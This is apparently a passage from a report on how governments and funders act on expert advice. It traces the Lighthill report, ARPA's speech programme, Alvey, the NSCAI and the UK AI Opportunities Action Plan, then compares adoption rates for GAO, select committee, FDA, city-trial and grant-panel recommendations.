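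Sutherland's most damaging complaint was that Lighthill had defined the bridge, his middle category, so loosely that its achievements could be assigned to another category. Winograd's program is a good example. So are Lighthill's forecasts, which counted robots that proved useful in factories as automation and robots that shed light on the mind as brain research. Sorted this way, the middle category can hardly contain a success. Lighthill could have answered that this was his point, since he doubted that the middle category had a purpose of its own.

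Needham saw that the two sides really disagreed about whether there are general principles of intelligence to be found. He mentioned one candidate, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about searching efficiently with heuristics, but did not expect many more. He also doubted that AI deserved credit for all the ideas its defenders claimed. Sixteen years earlier, for example, he had met the point that a computer cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning, and it was already old then.

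Michie objected to Lighthill's evidence as well as his argument. Lighthill had listed more than fifty people whose writings, letters or remarks he had used, but Michie said the leading Americans on the list, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, appeared only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. He implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robot. He also compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight, and argued that aerodynamics, not wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds.

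McCarthy, who ran AI research at Stanford, objected in a separate reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that the three categories left no room for the field's main scientific activity, which he took to be the study of problem-solving apart from any application and from the way brains do it. If one takes the scheme seriously, he wrote, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". He, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill in a televised event at the Royal Institution in June 1973.

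All these critics had interests at stake. Michie was asking for an expensive American computer, and Sutherland's proposals would have helped psychologists like himself. That does not make their arguments wrong, and Michie's complaint about whom Lighthill consulted is specific enough to check. Agar found Lighthill's initial list of outside contacts in the archive, and everyone on it worked in Britain.

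### The council's other expert opinion

While Lighthill was writing, the council had a second assessment under way. A panel of computer professionals reported on long-range computing research in an appendix to the 1972 review of computing science by the council's own committee. According to Michie, the panel considered the machine-oriented part of AI, which covered Lighthill's automation and bridge categories, and recommended that the council give this field "special encouragement". It listed computational logic, the analysis of visual scenes and the use of robots as research tools among the promising subjects.

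Lighthill named this review among the reports that should influence detailed decisions, together with a 1972 report on neurobiology from a joint panel with the Medical Research Council. The council could therefore draw on both Lighthill's opinion and the review's, which conflicted most directly on robots.

The symposium included Lighthill's survey in full but not the panel's report, which readers met mainly through Michie's praise and an attack by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical psychologist at Edinburgh who had been caught up in the quarrels around Michie's department. Longuet-Higgins complained that the panel had grouped its subjects together merely because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought. This was a fair criticism of the panel's reasoning, but it did not answer the panel's case for the individual subjects.

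The council followed Lighthill on robotics and cut its support for the field. The panel's opinion still gave some protection to work that could count as computer science. AI research continued on a smaller scale, with grants from the computing budget of the council's Engineering Board, whose computing committee had published the panel's report. Work on programming languages and automated logic was probably easier to defend there than robotics.

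| Conclusion | Source and kind | What followed | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robots and similar bridging work are failing | Lighthill, finding | The council cut robotics | Acted on |
| Automation and brain research are distinct enough to treat separately | Lighthill, finding | The council funded them separately and set up a panel for cognitive science | Acted on |
| Computer studies of the brain will advance if they stay close to psychology and neurobiology | Lighthill, finding | The new panel covered the study of thinking more broadly | Acted on in part |
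| Britain should decide only after comparing informed views | Lighthill, recommendation | The council published four comments, but had already refused a grant to the AI group at Aberdeen | Acted on in part |
| The 1970s are the wrong decade to start applying AI to teaching | Lighthill, recommendation | No known decision | Not coded |
| Machine intelligence deserves special encouragement | Computing panel, recommendation | Some computing work kept its support, but robotics lost it | Acted on in part (provisional) |
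| One panel should fund basic AI, formal linguistics and the psychology of thinking | Sutherland, recommendation | The council set up the cognitive science panel, but basic AI did not gain the standing he wanted | Acted on in part |

The council apparently took the idea for its cognitive science panel from the replies to Lighthill's report rather than from Lighthill. Sutherland proposed a panel reporting directly to the council's Science Board, and Longuet-Higgins suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects concerned. Lighthill had emphasised the nervous system, and Longuet-Higgins criticised him for caring more about the brain's hardware than its software.

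The separate funding of automation and brain research is also weaker evidence of Lighthill's influence than it appears. The council already handled computing through one board and biology through another. Michie, Lighthill's fiercest British critic, wanted much the same division, with the engineers overseeing the machine-oriented work and the Science Board overseeing the rest.

### Did the report cause the cuts or license them?

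A report causes a decision if the funder would have decided differently without it. It licenses a decision if the funder already wanted to act and could now do so with less argument. Licensing is an example of what Boswell calls substantiating use.

The first reason to think the report caused the cuts is that robotics, which Lighthill singled out for condemnation, lost its money. General reductions in public spending in the 1970s can explain why the council had less to give, but not why robotics lost support while the study of thinking gained a panel. American scientists evidently believed that the matter was still open after the report was published. Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues from four American institutions wrote to Flowers in protest in May 1973, followed by Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute in June. In December another critic told the council that a crawler planned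 for exploring Mars was a practical example of the kind of research Lighthill had condemned. The loss of confidence in the field lasted almost a decade, until the government's Alvey programme brought new money in the 1980s.

The case for licence starts before the report was written, because the council was already worried about results when it commissioned Lighthill, and it gave him a steer. It refused the Aberdeen group's grant in 1972, before the public or most of the scientific community had seen his report. The refusal does not prove that the council had already decided, as some historians would argue, because Flowers had the report from 23 March 1972 and a refusal after that date could have been a response to it. It does show that the council did not wait for the public debate it was about to stage.

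Edinburgh's troubles also began before the report. The Royal Society describes friction over who should do the department's administration, which competition for computers made worse. The friction became so serious that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a new department. Gregory, another of the department's leading figures, had already left for Bristol when Lighthill drew up his list of contacts. The sociologist James Fleck, in a 1982 history that Agar quotes, adds that other departments with heavy teaching loads resented a group that had so much talent and publicity and did mostly research. When Lighthill sought a briefing in February 1972, he wrote to Alan Cook, a professor who was about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge. Agar suspects that Cook could speak particularly frankly. Local complaints may therefore have shaped the report, as well as the university's response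 to it.

The sequence of departments fits this account. Michie founded the original group in 1963, according to the University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh*. The joint department ended in 1970, a year before Flowers wrote to Lighthill, and a Department of Machine Intelligence took its place. In 1973, according to the university, a School of Artificial Intelligence and a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit replaced that department. The unit lasted until 1977, and Michie later continued his work partly with private money. The main department, founded in 1974, lasted until 1998.

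In 1982, when the council's successor was reconsidering his verdict, Lighthill wrote to its chairman that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh. He said the atmosphere it created "allowed the University to adopt arrangements" that moved Michie to the sidelines. He had a reason to exaggerate the benefits, but he was describing how the report made it easier for the university to solve a problem it already wanted to solve.

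The report probably served as justification for the cut in robotics and the reorganisation at Edinburgh, both of which followed from older complaints. It comes closer to being a cause of the field's wider loss of standing, because without it there would have been no famous text expressing the council's private doubts for others to quote. It may also have made the cuts deeper or faster, but settling that would require comparing the council's yearly grant totals for robotics with its spending on other subjects.

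### A checklist for dating a decision against a report

- Record when the funder commissioned the report, when the author delivered it, when it circulated privately and when the public could read it. Lighthill's commission and publication were about a year and a half apart, and the council had his conclusions for roughly the last year of that period.
- Date the funder's decision to the month, from a grant letter or committee minutes if possible. The year was not precise enough for the Aberdeen refusal.
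- Compare the decision with the delivery date. A decision made earlier cannot be a response to the finished report, although the funder may have heard the author's views in conversation.
- Look for what the funder told the author beforehand. If the letters are private, study the author's earlier opinions and ask who was left off the list of people consulted.
- Find out which version the funder read, and whether the public one omits anything about particular groups or grants.
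- List the other expert opinions the funder had at the time. If it had a favourable one and acted on the unfavourable one, ask what distinguished them apart from their quality.
- Check what was already happening to the budget and inside the institutions concerned, and whether comparable fields lost as much.
- Note any detail in the decision that appears in the report but not in the funder's earlier thinking. Such details are the best evidence that the report changed something, provided that nobody else had suggested them first.

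## Reviews that asked governments to spend more on AI

People remember the 1966 translation review and the Lighthill report partly because cuts followed them, but experts have also advised governments to spend more on AI. Officials can read that advice selectively too. They can approve a programme but give it less money than recommended, fund the research but not the safeguards, or agree to everything and deliver only some of it.

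Readers can easily mistake written agreement for spending. In the United States, authorising spending only permits it, and Congress provides the money in separate acts. Even after a government commits money, it may take years to get a computer working or assemble a team. The code "acted on" requires only a commitment, so it can apply long before anyone has delivered what the experts recommended.

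### A speech programme that may have met its targets

In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded speculative research for the US Defense Department, set out to build computers that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, began the programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His own advisory board, which included the AI pioneer Allen Newell, proposed a much easier goal of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more.

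The research groups demonstrated their systems in 1976. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the programme's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out in 1971 exactly how to test the systems, and researchers and ARPA officials disagreed about what the results meant. Some of the agency's own research managers believed the programme had failed. ARPA ended the programme without funding the second five years.

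The second five years get no outcome code because they were Roberts's plan rather than a known recommendation of the board. The board's targets are coded as "acted on". Harpy's result is harder to code. The managers who thought the programme had failed may have judged an ambiguous test honestly, but they were also under pressure to show military value. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 had limited the Defense Department to research of direct and apparent use to the military, although Roberts was still able to start the programme two years after it passed.

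ARPA, by then called DARPA, returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed beforehand on how to evaluate the systems. The annual tests helped successful techniques spread quickly, though critics thought they discouraged other approaches. The abandoned programme had been more productive than its managers realised. By the late 1990s, the leading commercial speech program came from Dragon Systems, whose founders had developed their statistical method at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975.

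### Alvey and the fear of Japan

In October 1981 the British Department of Industry sent six observers to the Tokyo launch of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a plan for a new kind of computer based on AI. They came home convinced that the Japanese were serious. Within a year a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom had recommended a five-year, £350 million programme of research shared among companies, universities and government laboratories. The programme would cover microchips, software engineering, AI and how people interact with machines.

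In the doctoral thesis *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, which drew on interviews with 61 people, Keliher (1987) traced the programme to an earlier dispute over funding. In September 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council, successor to the council that had commissioned Lighthill, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC and David Thomas of the council's Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided that the best defence was to propose a large national programme. Donald Michie had also been lobbying for a special programme in AI before the invitation from Tokyo arrived. Fear of Japan therefore gave ministers a reason to grant requests that British researchers were already making.

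Lighthill's verdict was still an obstacle for AI. Agar recounts that in 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer concluded that Lighthill had been right at the time. This allowed the council to support the field again without admitting a mistake. It also suited Needham, who had agreed with most of Lighthill's conclusions in 1973 and had since been to Tokyo and joined Alvey's committee. AI researchers renamed their subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems" because, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), they did not want the Lighthill review to taint it.

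AI researchers got less from the programme than its origins would suggest. In January 1982 a workshop of academics and officials at Abingdon had proposed spending £250 million "directed at a single focus", AI, including £30 million for AI research and another £30 million for demonstrations. Alvey's committee raised the total by about £100 million but cut AI research to £26 million, which lowered its share from 12 to 7 per cent. Microchips went up from £65 million to £90 million. Half the committee's twelve members came from computing, electronics and telecommunications companies. Needham, its only academic, joined after the first meeting, when members noticed that the universities had no representative. The man who wrote the microchip section told Keliher that he had reused a draft written for a European programme. The committee had dropped the workshop's main conclusion before ministers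 received the report, so the ministers' reading of it cannot explain why AI got so little.

The committee had asked the government to pay about £233 million, roughly two-thirds of the total, including 90 per cent of the cost of industrial research whose results had to be widely shared. In his introduction, Keliher treats the 90 per cent as a share of the whole package, but he makes clear in a later chapter that it applied only to part. Ministers agreed to £200 million. That equals the universities' £50 million plus half of all other costs, so companies probably lost the 90 per cent rate altogether.

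Some of that money may not have been new. The Ministry of Defence, which put in £40 million, had been planning its own programme on fast microchips and merged it into Alvey's. A Department of Industry official told Keliher that the big companies would have done much of the microchip work anyway, at their own expense or with defence contracts.

Officials close to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, criticised the report's vague objectives, and it contained no cost-benefit analysis. Thatcher doubted that rival British firms would collaborate as Japanese firms did, and while in opposition she had argued that the state should not try to organise how businesses ran themselves. She approved the report anyway. Her government disliked funding work close to a saleable product, and *Creating an innovation ecosystem for AI*, from Alliance Manchester Business School, blames this for how little ministers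 did to involve users, train people or provide patient investment.

### Nineteen recommendations, not 190

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission published a 756-page final report in March 2021.

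Simonite's Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) reported that, by the commission's own count, 19 of its recommendations had entered legislation, all in the defence act that Congress approved in December 2020. A former spokesperson for the commission also gave the figure of 19 to The Batch, an AI newsletter. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) reported that the recommendations had entered more than 190 laws in 2021 alone and cited Wired, but the Wired article contains no such number. The larger number is probably a slip, and is implausible given that the United States had few laws specifically about AI, as Simonite noted.

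All 19 recommendations entered the act about three months before the final report came out. The commissioners had planned this, explaining in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) that the timetable for that year's defence legislation and budget was too important to miss. They gave lawmakers draft legislation to copy. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanked government departments for lending staff and thanked congressional aides for working closely with the commission. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* described the commission's plan to get more proposals into the next defence act. Because the commission worked so closely with lawmakers, some of the 19 may have been things Congress already wanted.

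Most of the known examples fitted into existing parts of the Pentagon. One had the head of its Joint AI Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, and another used an existing exchange programme to bring in staff from technology companies. The commission's former spokesperson also listed funding for AI research outside defence, but a defence act only authorises spending, so including that item did not fund the research. The final report then asked for much more. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* described a request for $40 billion for AI research and development, which the commissioners called a "modest down payment for future breakthroughs". The count of 19 cannot include this request because it came after the act had passed.

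Congress acted more slowly on the safeguards. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) lists what the commissioners wanted: compulsory assessments of AI's impact and risks, an independent auditor, a larger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. In November 2021 Congress was still considering whether to include formal assessments of risks to privacy and civil liberties in the next defence act. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) gave privacy and civil liberties their own chapter, as it did AI in warfare, so emphasis alone does not explain the difference. Timing may explain some of it, if the commission proposed the safeguards only at the end.

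The commission's critics thought the report itself was one-sided. EPIC, a privacy organisation that had sued the commission for its documents, objected that the commissioners proposed no substantive limits on AI for Congress to enact. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the commission "extraordinarily conflicted" because companies represented on it stood to gain from Pentagon contracts. Bajraktari replied that most commissioners came from outside the industry. A legislator who read the report as mainly a case for using more AI was not misreading it, whether or not conflicts of interest affected the text.

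Even a legal requirement may produce very little. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) examined a later defence act that ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. By 30 June there was no public sign of whether the committee existed, though the law did not require the Pentagon to announce it.

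### Fifty recommendations and one official count

British ministers replied to Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations on the day they published his AI Opportunities Action Plan. They marked 47 "Agree" and two "Partially agree", and answered the remaining one, on text and data mining, by pointing to a consultation.

Some of the replies marked "Agree" were narrower than the recommendation. Clifford asked the UK government to require all regulators to report publicly each year on how they had enabled AI innovation. Ministers promised only that departments would request reports from regulators with significant AI activity. A year later the government had issued guidance, but the reports had not yet appeared. Clifford also asked for a long-term computing plan with a ten-year investment commitment. The government promised a ten-year "roadmap", which did not have to include funding. Ministers have since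 published the roadmap and committed £2 billion up to 2030.

That £2 billion was for Clifford's most expensive kind of request, a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity by 2030. The UK government reported that capacity rose from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025 (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). Much of the increase probably came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that can hardly have been a response to Clifford, since ministers had already mentioned it in their reply to him. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, 20 times the 2025 figure, so almost all of the expansion is still to come.

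As of early December 2026, the latest official count still appears to be the one from 29 January 2026, which listed 38 actions as met. This makes the other 12 hard to assess. *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), by the technology industry association techUK, welcomed the progress and named computing "planning" among the strongest areas, so the count includes steps that come well before a finished facility.

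The same department has since delayed other commitments. In May 2026 Mian, its most senior civil servant, gave Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later dates for five recommendations on the use of AI in government, citing limited resources and a reorganisation (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). One was a framework for buying AI, now due in September 2026. The recommendations were the committee's, but Clifford had asked for something similar, which ministers had promised for summer 2025. In July Mian still described a plan for the digital workforce as "forthcoming".

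Ministers had also promised in 2025 to consult on a law covering the most powerful AI models. Their progress report a year later contained nothing about this promise or their offer to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing, although the institute had its £240 million.

### Rivalry, cost or a ready agency

The sample below includes recommendations whose outcomes are reasonably easy to trace, so its proportions are not estimates of how often funders follow advice.

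| Review | Recommendation | What followed | Suitable office already in place? | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA speech board, 1971 | Aim for 1,000 words and a limited number of speakers | $3 million a year for five years | Yes | Acted on |
| Alvey, 1982 | Run a shared research programme in four technologies | 198 projects involving 115 firms | Partly, with a new directorate | Acted on |
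| Alvey, 1982 | Government should pay about two-thirds | £200 million of £350 million | Yes | Acted on in part |
| NSCAI, 2020 | Head of the Joint AI Center should report to the deputy secretary | Defence act required it | Yes | Acted on |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Spend $40 billion on AI research and development | Spending figure missing | Partly | Not coded |
| NSCAI, 2021 | Require assessments of risks to privacy and civil liberties | Congress was considering it in November 2021 | No | Acknowledged only |
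| Clifford, 2025 | Expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | £2 billion committed | Yes | Acted on |
| Clifford, 2025 | Make a ten-year computing investment commitment | Roadmap published, money committed to 2030 | Yes | Acted on in part |
| Clifford, 2025 | Require all regulators to report yearly | Guidance issued, reports still to come | No, many separate regulators | Acted on in part |
| Clifford, 2025 | Create a unit to partner with AI companies | Up to £500 million | No | Acted on |

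Rivalry between countries probably helps explain why governments provided money at all. Thatcher's government would probably not have paid for Alvey without competition from Japan, and peers were still citing foreign spending in their arguments after the programme had begun. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1984), one pointed to American incentives expected to add $3 billion to companies' research over five years. Ministers in 2025 warned that countries without their own AI breakthroughs would have to buy them from others. But competition with a rival is a reason to adopt all of a report's recommendations, so it does not explain why a government picks some over others. The NSCAI case is the best test, because the commissioners presented their safeguards as part of the competition with China too, and the safeguards still lagged. Bajraktari told Simonite that the way Americans used AI distinguished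 them from China.

Cost does not explain which recommendations governments acted on. Britain has made more progress on a £2 billion computing programme than on annual reports from regulators, which would cost very little. Cost had more effect on how much governments paid. Companies got a programme on less generous terms than Alvey recommended, and British regulators got £12.5 million from two funds, while the new unit for AI companies got up to £500 million.

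Having an existing agency matches more of the outcomes in the table. The Joint AI Center and the British computing programme existed before the experts recommended anything for them. Ready-made text also helped, as with the NSCAI's draft legislation and the European plan behind Alvey's microchip section. There are two clear exceptions. Britain built its unit for AI companies from nothing, and ARPA's speech programme did not get its second five years despite having an office and experienced contractors.

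The table also fits the explanation that funders prefer recommendations that benefit someone. People want computing capacity, research grants and a more powerful post, while privacy assessments and annual reports mostly create duties. This explanation is hard to separate from readiness, because an organisation that expects to benefit often has a plan prepared. The British safety institute is a partial test. Ministers funded it generously, so they were not avoiding safety as such, but a year after promising to consult on a law to bind the companies, they had nothing to report on it.

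## How often funders follow expert advice, and which advice

A few well-documented reviews can suggest why governments act on some recommendations, but measuring how often they do requires counting many recommendations. The result is a base rate, the share of comparable recommendations that funders acted on in the past, which forecasters adjust for what is special about a case. There seems to be no base rate for advice on AI, so forecasters have to borrow from auditing, parliamentary committees, drug regulation, city government and research grants, where published rates range from 27 to 88 per cent.

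### Auditors and select committees

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress and publishes the share of its past recommendations that they have implemented. GAO's *Performance* gives 76 per cent for fiscal 2021, 77 for 2022, 75 for 2023, 70 for 2024, 77 for 2025 and 78 for 2026, when the target was 80. Since fiscal 2025 GAO has measured implementation after five years instead of four, which probably explains part of the rise from 70 to 77.

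The average hides large differences between agencies and topics. Legis1, a news service covering Congress, reported in August 2026 that NASA had made no progress in a year on four priority GAO recommendations, including one on the cost of its Moon programme. GAO also advises Congress. According to FEDmanager's *GAO*, auditors have sent lawmakers more than 1,150 recommendations since 2000, and nearly a quarter were still unresolved in April 2026. Congress did not necessarily adopt the rest, because GAO also closes recommendations that events have made obsolete.

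Ministers accept a much smaller share of recommendations from British select committees, the groups of MPs who scrutinise government departments. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London studied seven of these committees over the years 1997 to 2010 and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation's summary, ministers accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations, and a similar share went into effect, though not necessarily the same ones. About 40 per cent of the recommendations asked for a small change or for ministers to continue what they were doing, and only about 20 per cent concerned flagship policies. Recommendations for small changes were more likely to succeed, but roughly a third of those for significant change also did.

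Auditors mostly propose fixes to programmes an agency already runs, and the agency usually comments on a draft first. MPs are more likely to dispute the policy itself. These differences alone could explain much of the gap between GAO's rate and the committees'.

### Drug advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a medicine. These votes are easy to compare with the agency's decisions because both are usually yes or no. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) compared 298 votes on drugs from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions and found that they matched in 88 per cent of cases. The agency approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees favoured (97 per cent), but turned down only 40 of the 60 that they opposed (67 per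 cent).

In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices. They found that the FDA departed from the advice 22 per cent of the time, and more often when the committee was divided. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. Three-quarters of the departures were stricter than the advice, whereas Daval and colleagues found that the FDA most often departed by approving a drug after a negative vote. The length of the follow-up may explain the conflict. Daval and colleagues tracked decisions until November 2022, by which time a company with a rejected drug could have returned with better data and won approval. That later approval would count as agreement if the committee had voted for the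 drug, and as a departure if it had voted against.

The FDA followed advice on safety least often. BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* reported that the agency went against 48 per cent of committee votes on safety, almost always by doing less than the committee had recommended.

Even a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence. Daval and colleagues offered three explanations: the advisers persuade the FDA, they correctly guess what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA sets up the committee to favour the answer it wants. The agency also decides when to ask. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 55 per cent of the drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, but only 6 per cent of those approved in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on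 the agency, concludes that it uses committees to gain public legitimacy, which resembles Boswell's legitimising use. Vote counts are consistent with that motive but cannot establish it.

BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who found that the FDA went against its advisory committees in three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16 per cent of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. The analysts also reported that the agency decided in September 2025 to phase out committee meetings on individual drugs, so the earlier rate may soon no longer apply.

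### Cities that ran their own trials

American cities provide the best evidence on what officials do with research they took part in. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services. Most trials tested a new or reworded letter, postcard or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff helped design the messages, and the cities settled legal and political objections before the trials began.

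Over the year from March 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved. They counted a trial as adopted if the department had used a tested message at any time afterwards and the message kept at least half of the planned changes. By this fairly generous standard, cities adopted 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 per cent.

The trial results hardly affected which messages cities adopted. Cities adopted 25 per cent of the messages that had no effect or a harmful one, 25 per cent of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30 per cent of those with a significant positive effect. Adoption rose with effect size, from 17 per cent in the bottom third to 38 per cent in the top third, but in a sample this small the difference could be due to chance.

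Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending a similar message. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing messages (67 per cent) and 6 of 52 new ones (12 per cent). The gap was similar for online messages, so printing and postage do not explain it. It also appeared between trials in the same city, so the general competence of the city does not explain it either. When a city did not adopt a new message, it sent nothing after the trial.

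DellaVigna and colleagues therefore blame organisational inertia. An existing letter already has staff and a routine behind it, so changing the wording is easy, while a new letter needs someone to set up the process again. They acknowledge that officials may also have had stronger beliefs about the letters they already sent, but they could not observe those beliefs.

They also estimated how far the trial results moved officials' beliefs, using a standard formula for combining an earlier opinion with new evidence:

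belief after the trial = *w* × trial result + (1 − *w*) × belief before the trial

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when officials were unsure beforehand or the trial was precise. The researchers estimated it at 0.13 for the median trial, so officials acted as if they had already largely made up their minds. But the model would also give a low weight to a department that believed the result but never sent the letter.

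Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics, to predict them. Their average guess for the overall adoption rate was close, at 32 per cent, but they expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, when the real figure was 55. Government workers did better, but still guessed only 22. Knowing the overall rate therefore did little to help people predict which trials the cities would adopt.

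### Grant panels that staff can override

Hundreds of times a year, staff at research agencies decide how closely to follow the scores that outside experts give to proposals. At the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy research for the US government, programme directors on three-year terms make most of these decisions. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines how the directors used their discretion on 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015.

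In one battery programme, the director funded nine of 74 proposals. Goldstein and Kearney counted how many of those nine ranked outside the top nine by average score, and did the same for each programme. Of 165 completed projects, 55 per cent fell below their programme's cutoff. About 69 per cent would have if directors had chosen at random, so the scores had some influence on directors' choices. Each extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by about 19 percentage points.

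The directors read the reviews selectively, but not arbitrarily. Between two proposals with the same average score, they tended to prefer the one on which reviewers disagreed. A very high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, and a very low score from another did little harm. Several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments.

Projects below the cutoff did as well on average as the others in publications, patents and commercial progress, so the overrides did not obviously waste money. However, the data end by early 2016, which is too early to judge most energy research. Kearney also works for an investment firm that invests in some companies funded by ARPA-E.

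The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also allows its institutes to override peer reviewers' rankings. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements for Documenting Peer Review* (2021) examined 540 grants that six NIH institutes had awarded in fiscal 2018. The institutes had funded 109 of them ahead of better-ranked applications. The neurology institute did so for 8 of its 184 grants, and the diabetes institute for 67 of its 130. In an earlier inquiry, the inspectors found that the environmental health institute had overridden the ranking for 14 per cent of its grants on bisphenol-A, a chemical used in plastics, compared with 4 per cent of its other grants. An agency-wide rate would therefore be a poor guide to any one institute or subject.

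NIH staff have always been free, on paper, to depart from reviewers' recommendations. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes to research funding, notes that federal regulations call those recommendations "advisory only". But about half of the institutes used to set paylines, score cutoffs that largely decided which applications got money. NIH (2025) ended paylines and told institutes to weigh scores alongside priorities, strategic plans and budgets. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* reported that the change could let political appointees block grants that would normally succeed.

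Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog, describes two proposals from 2026 that go further. In May the White House budget office proposed a regulation telling senior appointees to use their own judgement and not routinely defer to reviewers. In August NIH proposed sorting applications into three broad categories and hiding the exact scores from the officials who make the decisions. The blog cautions that NIH does not say it wants appointees to overrule scientists. If both proposals take effect, however, the 2018 rates will be out of date, and new overrides will be much harder to count.

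### What the adopted advice has in common

The evidence for the advantage of an existing office now goes beyond a few famous reviews. The city trials also help distinguish this advantage from another explanation, that funders prefer advice that benefits somebody. A reminder to pay a bill benefits a city in much the same way whether or not the city has sent one before, yet cities kept reminders far more often when they had already been sending them. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed a study of Brazilian mayors and similarly found that evidence about taxpayer letters had more effect in cities that already sent them.

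British ministers accept committee recommendations for small changes more often than those for large ones, and the FDA follows unanimous advice more often than divided advice. This doesn't mean experts should always ask for less. If a committee waters down its recommendations, ministers will accept more of them, but those recommendations may change nothing.

It is less clear whether specific wording makes advice more likely to be followed. Draft text saves officials work, as the draft legislation from America's AI security commission did for Congress. But tested letters are even more specific, and cities mostly left the new ones unused. Wording also affects how often advice is counted as followed, because a vague request to "support" something is easy to accept and hard to fail. A coder can record failure more clearly when the request is for a named sum by a named date.

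### Duties to reply and public tracking

US law requires federal agency heads to tell Congress what they are doing about recommendations from the Government Accountability Office. British governments have long committed to answering select committee reports within two months. Both practices give outsiders a written answer to check and make it harder for a department to ignore an awkward recommendation.

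Requiring officials to respond to advice does not guarantee a good response. US health department policy requires NIH institutes to justify each grant they fund out of rank order, but inspectors found little or no reasoning for 37 of 109 such grants. Three institutes explained every override, while the institute for minority health explained none. NIH had no central record of overrides, so it had to ask each institute to search its files by hand. In Australia, Brennan's *Analysing government responses to committee reports* found that the national government was performing very poorly at replying on time.

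Public tracking is useful because it continues after the first reply. Since 2012 the British government has published progress reports on recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending. *Implementing Public Accounts Committee Recommendations* (2023) used 14 of these reports to follow all 615 of the committee's recommendations from 2010 to 2012, which would have been impossible with only the first replies. Such follow-up produces admissions like Mian's letter of May 2026, which gave later dates for five recommendations on government AI.

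It is harder to establish whether tracking makes governments act. GAO has a legal duty, yearly follow-up and a high rate of advice being followed, but it differs from other advisers in its subjects and its access to agencies. When the city researchers asked officials what would most help them adopt successful messages, officials ranked priority from their leaders near the top, and simple reminders and stronger evidence at the bottom. A tracker that only sends reminders may therefore achieve little. Tracking probably works better when a minister or agency head expects questions about it from people who control the budget.

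### Why the rates are not comparable

| Advice | Who counted | What counted as following it | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO recommendations | GAO | Implemented within five years | Fiscal 2026 | 78% |
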